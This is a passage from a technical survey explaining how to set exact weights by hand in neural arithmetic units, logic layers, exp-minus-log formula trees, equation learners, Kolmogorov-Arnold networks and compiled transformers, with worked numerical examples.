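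To compute (a + b)(c + d), the NAU needs two outputs. The weights (1, 1, 0, 0) give a + b, and (0, 0, 1, 1) give c + d. An NMU with weights (1, 1) then multiplies the two sums. If the inputs are 2, 3, 4 and −6, the sums are 5 and −2 and the result is −10. Madsen and Johansen's example is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄). The NAU weights are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and the NMU weights are (1, 1), for a total of ten weights. For inputs of 1, 1.2, 1.8 and 2, the network computes 2.2 × 6 = 13.2.

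A stack of one NAU layer, one NMU layer and a final NAU can exactly express every polynomial with integer coefficients, using only the weights −1, 0 and 1. The first layer copies the inputs, and the NMUs multiply the copies. Multiplying two copies of x gives x², which no ReLU network can produce exactly. An NMU whose weights are all 0 outputs the constant 1. For 2x² − 3, the NMUs produce x² twice and 1 three times, and the final NAU adds the squares and subtracts the ones.

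Such a stack cannot divide, because its output is always a polynomial. If a polynomial p(x) equalled 1/x on some interval, then the polynomial x·p(x) − 1 would be zero at infinitely many points but −1 at x = 0, which is impossible. A similar argument rules out square roots. Madsen and Johansen left division out because dividing by numbers near zero produces very large results and disrupts training.

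The NMU is exact when its weights are exact, but it is more sensitive than the NALU to small weight errors. Suppose the weight on an ignored input is 0.001 instead of 0, and that input is five million. The NMU's factor for that input is about 5,001 instead of 1, so the product is thousands of times too large. The NALU's factor is five million to the power 0.001, or about 1.016.

Exact results do not always require discrete weights. Madsen and Johansen found this when they trained an image-recognition network and an NMU together to multiply handwritten digits. If the image network outputs 10d − 9 for each digit d, an NMU weight of 0.1 converts that output back to d. For a nine, the image network outputs 81, and the NMU computes 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. The product is then correct for every sequence of digits, although a weight of 0.1 does not correspond to any operation. Someone who inspected only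 the NMU would misread this network, because its rule depends on the weights of both parts. Madsen and Johansen added a penalty to discourage such solutions.

### The power unit

In *Neural Power Units*, Heim, Pevný and Šmídl (2020) returned to logarithms to recover division and roots. Their neural power unit (NPU) avoids the NALU's trouble with signs by using complex numbers, where negative numbers also have logarithms. For a negative x, the complex logarithm is ln|x| + iπ. Raising x to the power w multiplies this logarithm by w, and the real part of x^w is |x|^w · cos(πw). At w = 1 the cosine is −1, so the real part is −|x|, which equals x.

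The simpler version, the RealNPU, has one real weight w and one relevance gate g for each input:

y = r₁^w₁ · r₂^w₂ · … · cos(π(w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …))

In this formula, r = g(|x| + ε) + 1 − g, and k equals g for a negative input and 0 otherwise. The unit clamps g between 0 and 1. When g = 0, r is 1 and k is 0, so the input doesn't affect the output, whatever its weight. For −3 × 2, with all weights and gates at 1, the magnitude is 6 and the cosine is cos(π) = −1, so the output is −6, apart from ε. For −3 × −2, the cosine is cos(2π) = 1, so the output is 6, again apart from ε.

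The full NPU gives each input a second, imaginary weight q:

y = exp(w₁ ln r₁ − πq₁k₁ + …) · cos(q₁ ln r₁ + πw₁k₁ + …)

The dots stand for the same terms for the other inputs. Heim and colleagues added the imaginary weights to help training. For ordinary multiplication and division, a person sets them to 0, which reduces the module to the RealNPU.

The weights are unrestricted, so they can be set to exactly 1, −1, 2 or 0.5. A weight of 0.5 gives a square root. For an input of 9, the output is (9 + ε)^0.5, which is approximately 3. For −9, the output is 0, because the root is the imaginary number 3i and the unit keeps only the real part. A weight of 1/3 gives 2 as the cube root of 8, but for −8 it gives 2·cos(π/3) = 1 instead of the real cube root, −2. Roots are therefore valid only for positive inputs.

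Weights other than −1, 0 and 1 can still be easy to interpret. Heim and colleagues tested their unit on a simulated epidemic with susceptible, infectious and recovered groups of sizes S, I and R. New infections occur at a rate of 0.06·√(I·S), infectious people recover at a rate of 0.05·I, and recovered people become susceptible again at a rate of 0.01·R. To set these equations by hand, one NPU output gives S and I weights of 0.5, which yields √(I·S), and two more pass I and R along. An NAU then combines the three results with these weights:

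| Output | √(I·S) | I | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in S | −0.06 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Change in I | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Change in R | 0 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

The paper's matrix has a plus sign on the last coefficient, which contradicts the paper's equation for R. At the simulation's starting point, with S = 100, I = 0.01 and R = 0, the square root is 1, and S, I and R change by −0.06, 0.0595 and 0.0005. These changes add up to zero, as they should when people only move between groups.

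No setting removes the constant ε. Cancelling it would require 1 − g + gε to be 0, so g would have to be 1/(1 − ε), which is slightly more than 1, and the clamp keeps g from exceeding 1. Heim and colleagues keep the error small by making ε the machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next number the computer can represent. In 32-bit arithmetic, ε is about 0.00000012, and rounding removes its effect completely for inputs of 4 or more. Near zero, it can still change the meaning of a formula. When nobody is infectious, the epidemic equations predict no new infections. But the hand-set network computes √(ε × 100), or about 0.0035, as its square root, so infections begin at a rate of 0.0002 and start an epidemic.

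### The Domain Mixed Unit

A more recent design leaves even fewer numbers to set. In the unit described in *The Domain Mixed Unit*, two operand weights, o₁ and o₂, are fixed by hand at (1, 1) or (1, −1), and training has to find only a pair of gate values. The unit computes two magnitudes, each with its own sign:

linear: o₁|x₁| + o₂|x₂|, with the sign tanh((o₁|x₁| + o₂|x₂|)/T)

logarithmic: o₁ ln|x₁| + o₂ ln|x₂|, with the sign cos(πn)

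Here T is a fixed constant and n is the number of negative inputs. The gate mixes the two signs directly, but it mixes the logarithms of the two magnitudes. An exponential then undoes the logarithm. Gate values of (1, 0) select the linear result, and values of (0, 1) select the logarithmic one. Depending on the gate, the unit adds or multiplies with operand weights of (1, 1), and subtracts or divides with weights of (1, −1).

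The logarithmic setting is exact over a wide range. For −3 × 2, n is 1, so the sign is cos(π) = −1 and the output is −6. The setting is inexact only when the unit replaces very small inputs with a minimum value or caps very large results.

The linear setting is less accurate because it approximates the sign with tanh, which is very close to 1 or −1 when the result is far from zero but not when it is small. If T is 0.1, for example, 3.1 − 3 gives 0.076 instead of 0.1. A more serious error is that the printed formula uses absolute values, so it turns −2 + (−3) into about 5. The paper reports perfect test results for adding negative numbers, which this formula could not produce, so the tested program presumably uses the signed inputs.

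The paper also proposes a longer version that stores each result for later steps, with (a + b)/(c·d) as its example. A hand-written program for this takes three steps. The first adds a and b in linear form, the second multiplies c by d in logarithmic form, and the third divides the first result by the second, using operand weights of 1 and −1. For inputs of 2, 4, 1.5 and 2, the steps give 6, 3 and 2. The sign rule would need to change because it counts every negative input, including those the current step doesn't use.

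Every weight and gate in the table below has its nominal value, although the NALU and iNALU can only approach these values. The table uses ε = 10⁻⁷ throughout.

| Module | 2 × 3 | −3 × 2 | 0 × 5 | 6 ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 6.0000005 | 6.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 1.99999997 |
| iNALU | 6 | −6 | 0 | 2 |
| NMU | 6 | −6 | 0 | Not possible |
| RealNPU | 6.0000005 | −6.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 1.99999997 |
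| Domain Mixed Unit | 6 | −6 | 0 | 2 |

### Logic modules

Logical rules can be written as arithmetic if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Reimann and Schwung (2019), in *Neural Logic Rule Layers*, start with three formulas: "x and y" is xy, "x or y" is x + y − xy, and "not x" is 1 − x. These are exact when the inputs are 0 or 1, and two layers of them can express any logical rule. For "x or y but not both", the first layer computes "x and not y" and "y and not x", and the second joins them with "or". Reimann and Schwung point out that the logic doesn't hold for other inputs. For example, at x = 0.5, "x and x" gives 0.25 instead of 0.5.

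Their trainable layer only approximates these formulas. It computes "and" with the NALU's multiplicative formula and an ε of 0.00001, so "true and true" comes out as 1.00002 and "true and false" as 0.00001. The weights and the gates for negation and output are sigmoids, which never quite reach 0 or 1. For "or", the layer uses

1 − (1 − A₁x₁)(1 − A₂x₂)…

which would be exact if the weights A were exactly 1. Reimann and Schwung write this formula as a sum whose number of terms doubles with each input, and therefore describe it as expensive to compute. In the product form shown here, it takes only about one multiplication per input.

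A half-open gate usually means that the module has not converged on an operation, but in this layer it can be used to compute a mean. With the output gate at one half, the layer averages its "and" and "or" results, xy and x + y − xy. Their average is (x + y)/2, the mean of the inputs, apart from small errors from ε and the weights. Reimann and Schwung also suggest setting the initial weights to match known rules and then training the network.

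For comparisons such as x₁ > x₂, Faber and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Neural Status Registers*, copied a method from computer processors. A processor subtracts one number from the other and records whether the difference d is positive and whether it is zero. Their module replaces these two bits with smooth functions and combines them:

output = σ(A·tanh(λd) + B·(1 − 2·tanh(λd)²) + C)

Here A, B and C are weights, and λ is a constant that a person chooses in advance. With λ = 1, the settings A = 40, B = 0 and C = −15 test whether x₁ > x₂ for integers. The output is about 0.0000003 when the numbers are equal and within a millionth of 1 when x₁ is larger by at least 1. If a later step only checks whether the output exceeds one half, the comparison is exact for all integers. (With more than two inputs, the module also has to select which ones to compare, and it does this with another smooth function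 that never excludes the others completely.)

Faber and Wattenhofer warn that testing for equality fails when unequal numbers may differ by as little as 0.5. The zero bit should be negative for such a difference, but at λ = 1 its smooth version is 0.57, and they note that the weight B cannot correct the sign. However, the weight C can make the sigmoid's input negative. With A = 0, B = 100 and C = −80, the input is 20 for equal numbers and about −23 for numbers that differ by 0.5, and larger differences make it more negative. Exact weights for the yes-or-no answer therefore exist even in this case. In their experiments, the module learned equality only once λ was at least 1 divided by the smallest difference, but this is a limit of training, since suitable weights exist at a smaller λ.

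The output only approximates 1 or 0, which matters if a later layer uses it as a number. Faber and Wattenhofer used their module to choose between two formulas, multiplying one result by the output and the other by 1 minus the output. Multiplying by 0.999 instead of 1 changes small numbers very little, but it turns 6,561 into about 6,554. For integers, the pair of ReLU units described earlier avoids this error because its output is exactly 1 or 0.

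## Setting weights in networks built from formulas

An arithmetic module has only a few operations. Other networks use functions such as exponentials, logarithms and sines as their units, so suitable weights turn the whole network into an ordinary formula. The most extreme design uses a single operation throughout. Its weights are easy to set by hand, but training rarely finds them once the formula is more than a few steps long.

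### One operation for a whole calculator

Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, introduced the operation

eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y)

whose name is short for "exp minus log". Together with the constant 1, it generates everything on a list of 36 calculator items, including the four arithmetic operations, powers, roots, trigonometric functions and constants such as π. Digital electronics has a similar building block in the NAND gate, since copies of that one gate are enough for any logic circuit.

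Since ln(1) = 0, eml(x, 1) is exp(x), and eml(1, 1) is the number e. The logarithm takes three copies of the operation:

ln z = eml(1, eml(eml(1, z), 1))

Ipek (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Networks with the Exp-Minus-Log Operator*, proves this by working outward from the innermost copy:

eml(1, z) = e − ln z

eml(e − ln z, 1) = exp(e − ln z) = e^e/z

eml(1, e^e/z) = e − ln(e^e/z) = ln z

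In the third line, the logarithm of (e^e)/z is e − ln z, so subtracting it from e leaves ln z. For z = 2, the three lines evaluate to 2.025, 7.577 and 0.693, and the last is ln 2.

Subtraction follows, because eml(ln x, exp y) = x − y. Exponentials, logarithms and subtraction are enough to build the rest of the calculator's functions. A sum x + y is x − (0 − y), a product xy is exp(ln x + ln y), and sines and cosines come from exponentials of imaginary numbers.

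Odrzywołek found the operation by computer search. The program tested each candidate formula at a single point, such as x = 0.577216 and y = 1.28243, chosen because its values are unlikely to satisfy a false formula by coincidence. Separate symbolic and numerical checks then confirmed the formulas that passed.

### Weights for an eml tree

Every eml formula is a tree in which each node has two inputs. To make the tree trainable, Odrzywołek fixes its depth and gives each input the form α + βx + γf, where x is the variable and f is the output of the node below. The weights (1, 0, 0) select the constant 1, (0, 1, 0) select x, and (0, 0, 1) select f. The bottom nodes have nothing below them, so their inputs have no γ. A tree with two levels has 14 weights:

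F(x) = eml(α₁ + β₁x + γ₁·eml(α₃ + β₃x, α₄ + β₄x), α₂ + β₂x + γ₂·eml(α₅ + β₅x, α₆ + β₆x))

These settings express three formulas exactly. Any weight of a listed node that the table leaves out is 0.

| Formula | Top node, left input | Top node, right input | Lower left node |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(x) | β₁ = 1 | α₂ = 1 | Not used |
| e | α₁ = 1 | α₂ = 1 | Not used |
| exp(exp(x)) | γ₁ = 1 | α₂ = 1 | β₃ = 1, α₄ = 1 |

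In the last row, the lower node computes eml(x, 1) = exp(x), and the top node takes the exponential of that result. The weights of an unused node can have any values that keep its output finite, so many settings express the same formula.

A tree with n levels has 5·2ⁿ − 6 weights. The logarithm needs three levels, and so 34 weights, but a person can read their values off the formula. The top node receives 1 and f, the node below it receives f and 1, and the bottom node receives 1 and x. Ipek proves in three lines of algebra that this setting is correct for every positive x.

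The weights could also take values other than 0 and 1. Setting β₁ to −0.5 in the first row gives exp(−0.5x), whereas building −½ from only eml and 1 takes 31 symbols. Odrzywołek still trains the weights towards 0 and 1, because only those values produce a pure eml formula.

### Hardening and snapping

During training, each input is a mixture of 1, x and f, such as 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.3f. Odrzywołek gets these shares by passing the input's three weights through softmax, a function that turns any numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. Ordinary gradient training first reduces the error on the data. A hardening phase then pushes the shares towards 0 or 1, and snapping sets each one to exactly 0 or 1.

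Snapping is necessary because softmax, like the sigmoids of the NALU, never quite reaches 0 or 1. Snapping also turns the approximation into an exact formula that a person can compare with the target by algebra. In successful runs, the mean squared error after snapping was about 10⁻³², which is rounding error. An early trial on data from ln x produced exactly the three-node formula above, so the result also held outside the range of the data.

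Odrzywołek then made over 1,000 training runs with different random starts. Training recovered the formula in 100% of runs at depth 2, about 25% at depths 3 and 4, and under 1% at depth 5. At depth 6 it failed in all 448 attempts, but a true success rate of up to about 0.7% could produce that result, so it doesn't establish that depth 6 is harder than depth 5. When runs started from the correct weights with random noise added, training returned to the exact values every time, even at depths 5 and 6. Deep trees therefore have exact weights that training can reach from nearby, but random starts almost never lead to them.

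This limitation is serious because useful formulas are deep. The shortest known eml formula for the product of two variables has eight levels, while the neural multiplication unit needs only two weights of 1.

### Length, complex numbers and infinities

*Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* (2026) writes out the product:

x·y = eml(eml(1, eml(eml(eml(1, eml(eml(1, eml(1, x)), 1)), y), 1)), 1)

The formula for the product is 17 symbols long, counting each eml, variable and 1 as a symbol. Odrzywołek found this length by direct search. His compiler, which translates ordinary formulas step by step, produces 41 symbols for the same product.

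| Operation | Direct search | Compiler |
|---|---|---|
| exp(x) | 3 | 3 |
| ln x | 7 | 7 |
| x − y | 11 | 83 |
| −x | 15 | 57 |
| x·y | 17 | 41 |
| x/y | 17 | 105 |
| x + y | 19 | 27 |

Long formulas are also slow to run. Ipek (2026), in *Evaluating the Exp-Minus-Log Sheffer Operator for Battery Characterization*, estimated that simulating a battery in eml form would take 25 to 50 times as long as using the standard formula. The operation count behind this estimate is about twice too high, because it includes every symbol as an eml evaluation, and the 17-symbol formula for a product contains only eight evaluations. Even so, each evaluation requires an exponential and a logarithm, while most steps in the standard formula need only one multiplication or addition.

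The product formula passes through complex numbers even for some ordinary inputs. Its innermost node computes e − ln x, and a later step takes the logarithm of that value. For 2 × 3, the value is 2.025 and every intermediate result is real. Once x exceeds e^e, or about 15.15, the value is negative and its logarithm is complex, so computing 16 × 2 involves complex numbers even though the result is 32. A formula for the sine has to use complex numbers, because Hardy proved a century ago that real exponentials, logarithms and arithmetic cannot produce a function that oscillates forever.

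Complex logarithms are a further difficulty because every nonzero number has infinitely many. Software normally uses the principal branch, on which ln(−1) = iπ, but the eml formula for the logarithm gives −iπ for an input of −1. The innermost node gives e − iπ, the exponential of that is −e^e, and the last step gives e − ln(−e^e) = e − (e + iπ) = −iπ. The wrong sign disappears if a later step takes the exponential, as in the product formula, but it would make a formula for the imaginary unit wrong. Odrzywołek's compiler corrects the sign separately.

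Some formulas also rely on infinities. The formula for −x in *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* computes ln(e − x), takes its exponential and subtracts e. At x = e this requires ln 0. With the conventions ln 0 = −∞ and exp(−∞) = 0, the result is 0 − e, which is correct. The numerical libraries NumPy and PyTorch follow these conventions, while plain Python stops with an error. The proof checker Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and its library sets log 0 to 0. Under that convention the formula gives 1 − e, about −1.72 instead of −2.72, so in Lean it does not compute −x for every x.

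### Follow-up work on the eml operator

Naskręcki has since produced Lean proofs that avoid the logarithm of zero. Odrzywołek (2026), in *Diversity of EML-type operators*, reports that these proofs support the original construction, with some qualifications for trigonometric functions. Some of the statements about those functions use different expressions for different inputs, or keep only the real or imaginary part of a result. The same paper narrows the claim in the original title, because mathematicians often count the roots of any polynomial equation as elementary, and eml formulas cannot express the roots of a general fifth-degree equation.

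The operation also has relatives. Stachowiak (2026), in *Algebraic structure behind Odrzywołek's EML operator*, traced its power to two ingredients, a function paired with its inverse and an operation such as subtraction that comes from a commutative group. Replacing subtraction with division gives exp(x)/ln(y), which works with the constant e. Odrzywołek hopes that some relative will be easier to train, and proposes a network closer to the usual kind. Its units compute F(z) = exp(z) + ln z, and its layers take ratios of weighted sums. An exact exponential is then available:

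exp(z) = (F(3z) − F(z) − ln 3)/(F(2z) − F(z) − ln 2) − 1

The logarithms cancel and leave (e^(3z) − e^z)/(e^(2z) − e^z), which simplifies to e^z + 1 but is undefined at z = 0. Odrzywołek has not tested whether such a network can be trained.

*Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (Gupta and LaGrow, 2026) reports training experiments on three versions of a three-level tree, which differed in where the variables x and y could enter. For the target e − e^x + ln y, a version that admitted variables only at the bottom succeeded in 99.6% of runs. Odrzywołek's version, which also admits x at all the other nodes, never succeeded, although it can express everything the first version can. For e^e/(e^y − ln x), the first version succeeded in 17% of runs and Odrzywołek's in 100%. The two versions also used different starting weights, which probably account for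 part of the gap. In a test with a related operator, changing only the starting weights reduced one version's success rate from 84% to zero.

Gupta and LaGrow also found that many runs failed at snapping. Of 5,376 runs, 77% reached a close fit before snapping, but only 32% still fitted the data afterwards, and all of those had found the exact formula. A low training error is therefore poor evidence that the weights are near an exact setting, and snapping is a useful test because it ruins a false fit. Formulas in which both inputs of the top node came from equally deep branches failed in all 3,776 runs.

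A practical remedy is to train several versions and keep the formula with the lowest error on new data. Gupta and LaGrow tried this on the law for the current through a diode, which becomes e^x − 1, or eml(x, e), after rescaling. Out of 32 random starts, the three versions succeeded 18, 22 and 0 times, and choosing among them succeeded 28 times. The version that always failed could not express the formula.

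Giving each node more adjustable numbers makes it easier to fit a function closely but harder to recognise an exact fit. In *EML Trees Are Universal Approximators*, Germany, Abdo and Bakarji (2026) used nodes of the form a·exp(bx + c) + d·ln(ey + f), with six adjustable numbers each. A tree of seven nodes matched x³ − x to within 0.7%. They then tried to snap its 42 weights to whole numbers between −2 and 2, accepting a change if the error grew by no more than 30%. Only seven weights snapped, and no node ended up with whole numbers for all six of its weights. Results for four other target functions were no better, and they conclude that the results do not support calling the trees interpretable.

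But that experiment is weak evidence about whether training can find an exact setting. The paper's exact construction of x³ − x uses twelve nodes, too many for the trained tree. The program also replaced the logarithm with a smoothed version to avoid negative inputs, so even the weights from the construction would not have produced x³ − x exactly.

### Equation learners

Martius and Lampert introduced the equation learner in 2016. It resembles an ordinary network, but its layers combine units that compute different functions, such as sines, cosines and products. A person can express sin(x₁) + x₂² by hand by connecting x₁ to a sine unit and x₂ to both inputs of a product unit, then connecting both units to the output, which adds their results. These connections all have a weight of 1, and all other weights are 0. The network then computes the formula exactly for all real numbers.

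An equation learner is a formula throughout training, but usually one with dozens of unwanted terms. A penalty on nonzero weights shrinks those terms, and pruning removes the smallest. The network expresses the target formula only when the unwanted terms are gone and the remaining constants are right. Those constants can't be made exact by rounding them to 0 or 1. If training gives 0.0600013, a person has to decide whether the true coefficient is 0.06.

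### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Liu and colleagues introduced the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, in 2024. Each connection in a KAN has its own adjustable curve, and each node adds up the results. The curves are usually splines, made of polynomial pieces joined smoothly. A KAN that computes sin(x₁) + x₂² needs a sine curve on one connection and a parabola on another. A cubic spline can equal x² exactly on the interval it covers, but it cannot equal the sine on any interval, because no polynomial does.

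To obtain an exact sine, someone has to replace the trained spline with a named function. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which samples points from the spline, fits a·g(bx + c) + d to them for each function g in a library, and replaces the spline with the best-fitting function. After every spline has been replaced, the network is an ordinary formula, though not necessarily the correct one.

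The usual justification for the replacement is a close fit on the values that reached the connection during training. Sovrano and colleagues point out that several functions often fit the same curve almost equally well. For example, 200 − 200·cos(0.1x) is within 0.001 of x² everywhere between −1 and 1, but at x = 62.8 it is almost 0, while x² is about 3,944. A longer, taller cosine wave can match x² as closely as desired on any bounded range, so if the data contain any noise, a fit score on that range can't rule out a cosine.

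Sovrano and colleagues therefore test each candidate function in the whole network. They insert it, retrain briefly, measure the network's error on separate data, and keep the function with the lowest error. This prevents a poor choice on one connection from distorting the others. In their experiments, it reduced the median test error by up to 99.8% and made the resulting formulas more consistent from run to run. But within the range of the data, a network with the cosine would still predict as well as one with the square. Testing outside that range can distinguish them, and if the target is known, algebra can show which one matches it.

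Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, include named functions from the start of training. Each connection has a spline and a set of functions such as sin(x) and 1/x, each with a gate that switches it on or off. The gates use a sigmoid stretched to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clipped, so they can reach exactly 0 and 1. Networks are scored by the percentage of connections whose curves are close to a short formula on the values that reach them, ignoring connections with almost no effect. On sin(x)/x, their version scored 100%. A standard KAN predicted accurately but scored 0%, because it had split the function into unrecognisable curves.

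Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network expresses a rule exactly, since each curve only has to be close to a formula. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) fits six simple functions to the most active connections in each layer, but describes this as a check of smoothness and complexity, "not a claim of symbolic identification".

### How often these networks recover the true formula

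Tests on known formulas show that a network can predict accurately without recovering the exact formula. *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data* (2026) tested a modern equation learner on 31 physics equations from the AI-Feynman benchmark. The network predicted all 31 accurately, explaining over 99% of the variation in the test data, but it recovered the exact structure of only 19. PySR, a program that searches through formulas without using a neural network, often recovered the structure more reliably.

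Success rates are much higher when the available functions suit the target. The network in *MorphingNet* (2026) is itself a formula, which a separate recovery step simplifies after training. This step found the true formula in 96 of the 104 cases where its library contained the necessary functions. Another 34 trained networks had targets with functions missing from the library. The step reduced one network from 92 operations and 1,478 constants to 6 operations and 9 constants, leaving a test error of about 10⁻¹⁶.

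*ECSEL* (2026) restricts the search to sums of products of powers, such as 3√x/y − 2x². On target equations of this form, it recovered the formula in 96% of runs, compared with 56% to 59% for three more general methods. A user applying such a method to new data doesn't know in advance whether the true formula has the required form. When ECSEL missed the true formula, its predictions were usually still almost perfect, so test accuracy would not have revealed the mistake.

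## Setting weights in transformers

The modules and formula networks above take a fixed number of inputs. A transformer takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, so anyone who sets its weights must also decide how information moves between positions in the sequence. A compiler can generate the weights from a written program. People have also set them one at a time, most visibly in a 2026 contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers.

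### How attention moves information

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence, and each layer adds its results to these lists. Attention heads carry information between positions. A head uses weighted sums to compute a query, a key and a value from each list. The dot product of the query at one position and the key at another gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares proportional to e^score. The head returns the average of the values, weighted by these shares. This average is the plain mean when the scores are equal, and almost a copy of one value when that value's score is far above the others. After the attention heads, the MLP, a small network with one hidden layer, processes each position separately.

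### From a RASP program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. Every variable has one value per position. Elementwise instructions change each value separately, as an MLP does. A "select" instruction compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, and an "aggregate" instruction averages a variable over the marked positions. Together, select and aggregate correspond to one attention head.

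Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, c, x, the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr first builds a graph showing which variables depend on which. It then lists the values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum length are finite. It translates each operation separately. The comparison in the first line becomes an MLP, and the other two lines become one attention head. Tracr then assigns these parts to layers, gives each variable its own entries in the position lists, and writes out the weight matrices.

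In the compiled network, each position has a list of 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, with one entry for each possible token, one for each possible position, and a constant 1. The other two are is_x and frac_prevs. Tracr's layers always alternate between attention and MLP, starting with attention, but this program needs the MLP first. The first attention layer and the last MLP therefore do nothing.

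The working MLP sets is_x to 1 wherever the entry for the token x is 1. The attention head then gives a score of 100 to the current and earlier positions and 0 to later ones. A special marker at the start of the sequence gets a score of 50, so it receives almost no attention weight when the program selects at least one position. The marker is necessary because softmax weights always sum to 1, and it receives almost all of the weight when the program selects no positions. At the last position of x, a, c, x, the four tokens each get a quarter of the weight, so the head averages their is_x values of 1, 0, 0 and 1 to get 1/2.

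### Which parts of a compiled network are exact

Softmax only approximates the hard selection in the program, because no share is exactly zero. In this example the marker's share is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the last result is about 2.5 × 10⁻²³ below 1/2. That difference is too small to show up in ordinary computer arithmetic.

MLPs that map one category to another, such as tokens to tokens, are exact lookup tables. For numerical variables, Lindner and colleagues use MLPs that sort the input into buckets and return one value per bucket, which in general only approximates a continuous function. Counting the positions that a condition selects requires one such function. The attention head returns x = 1/(1 + w), where w is the count, and the MLP must recover w = 1/x − 1. No ReLU network can compute this exactly on an interval, but x can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to the maximum length, so one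 bucket for each value is enough. The buckets also absorb the small errors from softmax.

Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, which in most transformers rescales each position's list of numbers before a layer uses it. Rescaling would make the size of each variable depend on all the others, so a layer could receive a stored 1/2 as some other number. The compiled weights therefore fit a standard transformer only if it omits this step.

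Some RASP programs also need rewriting before Tracr can compile them. Suppose a program selects positions that meet condition A or condition B. Adding the scores for the two conditions gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does. Once these scores are multiplied by 100, softmax gives almost all the weight to positions that meet both conditions, so the head computes "and" instead of "or" whenever such a position exists. Lindner and colleagues prove that no choice of weights avoids this problem except for very restricted conditions, at least when the two conditions use separate variables. A programmer can avoid it by combining the variables into one, but the combined variable needs an entry for every pair of values.

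### Loops and parity

*ALTA: Compiler-Based Analysis of Transformers* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) presents a language and compiler that adds loops. ALTA compiles a program into one layer, which the transformer applies repeatedly with the same weights. Programmers write the MLP's behaviour as rules that mention only the variables that matter, so the compiler doesn't need a table of all possible combinations of variable values.

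One ALTA program solves PARITY, the test for an odd number of 1s. Each position starts with its bit and a "done" flag, which is initially set only at the first position. In each pass, a position that is not done checks its left neighbour. If the neighbour is done, the position sets its own flag and, if the neighbour's bit is 1, also flips its own bit. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the bits become 1, 1, 0, 1 after three passes, and the final 1 means "odd". Because attention here depends only on relative position, the same weights work for any length, but a string of n symbols needs n − 1 passes. The addition program similarly works leftwards from the units digit, carrying as it goes, so longer numbers also need more passes.

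Chiang and Cholak's hand-set transformer, mentioned at the start, needs only two layers, however long the string. Call the number of positions n, including a marker at position 0, and the number of 1s k. In the first layer, attention with equal scores returns k/n, which is the mean of the bits. The encoding of positions supplies i/n at position i. From these, the first MLP computes

(ReLU(k − i + 1) − 2·ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i − 1))/n

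which is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else. The network has thus turned the count into a mark on one position, and only needs to find out whether that position is odd or even. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even ones, and the network compares their results. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the mark is on position 3, so the first head returns the larger number and the answer is "odd".

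In this construction, the margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the next best, shrinks quickly as strings get longer. The mark has size 1/n, and averaging over n positions divides it by about n again, so at 1,000 symbols the margin is around a millionth, although Chiang and Cholak could enlarge it with layer normalisation. The construction suggests that the transformers they trained did not learn PARITY partly because flipping any single symbol has to reverse an answer that depends on a tiny difference.

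### A hand-set adder that follows the school method

Papailiopoulos started the AdderBoard contest in early 2026, after asking two coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could for ten-digit addition. One agent needed 6,080 parameters and the other 1,644. Entries must contain attention and produce the answer one digit at a time, using generic code that would run any language model. The code outside the network therefore can't line up the digits or track the carry. The contest ranks hand-coded and trained weights separately. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring a transformer. Liu estimates in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that a recurrent network, which can pass the carry from digit to digit, would probably need fewer than ten parameters.

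In *MLX 343 param qwen3 adder*, N8python published every weight of an adder for this task without explaining them, but the weights are regular enough to interpret. The network has two layers, and all numbers are written with the units digit first. The input is a 0, the ten digits of the first number, two 0s, the ten digits of the second number and a final 0.

**Aligning the digits.** Because of this fixed layout, the two digits needed for the next answer digit are always 22 and 10 positions back from the latest token, and the previous pair is 23 and 11 positions back. The network uses rotary position encoding, which turns each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, here one radian per step. The score is highest when query and key point in the same direction, so the weights only have to set the starting angles so that they line up at the right distance. In each layer, one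 head fetches a digit of the first number and another fetches a digit of the second. Angles repeat after a full turn, about 6.28 positions, so a digit six positions from the intended one also gets a fairly high score. Large weights widen the gap between the two scores, and the intended digit receives over 99.9% of the attention.

**Finding the carry.** The network can detect a carry from the previous pair of digits and the answer digit just written, even when the carry depends on a long chain of earlier digits, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1. The first layer adds the pair and compares the sum with the written digit. If the pair produced a carry, the written digit is 9 or 10 less than the sum; otherwise it is equal to the sum or one more. The first MLP therefore outputs 1 if the sum exceeds the written digit and 0 otherwise.

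**Computing the digit.** The second layer fetches the current pair and adds the carry, which gives a number s between 0 and 19. Its MLP computes

s − 10·ReLU(s − 9) + 10·ReLU(s − 10)

which is s up to 9 and s − 10 from 10 onwards. (The network actually uses a smooth relative of ReLU, so its results are slightly off.)

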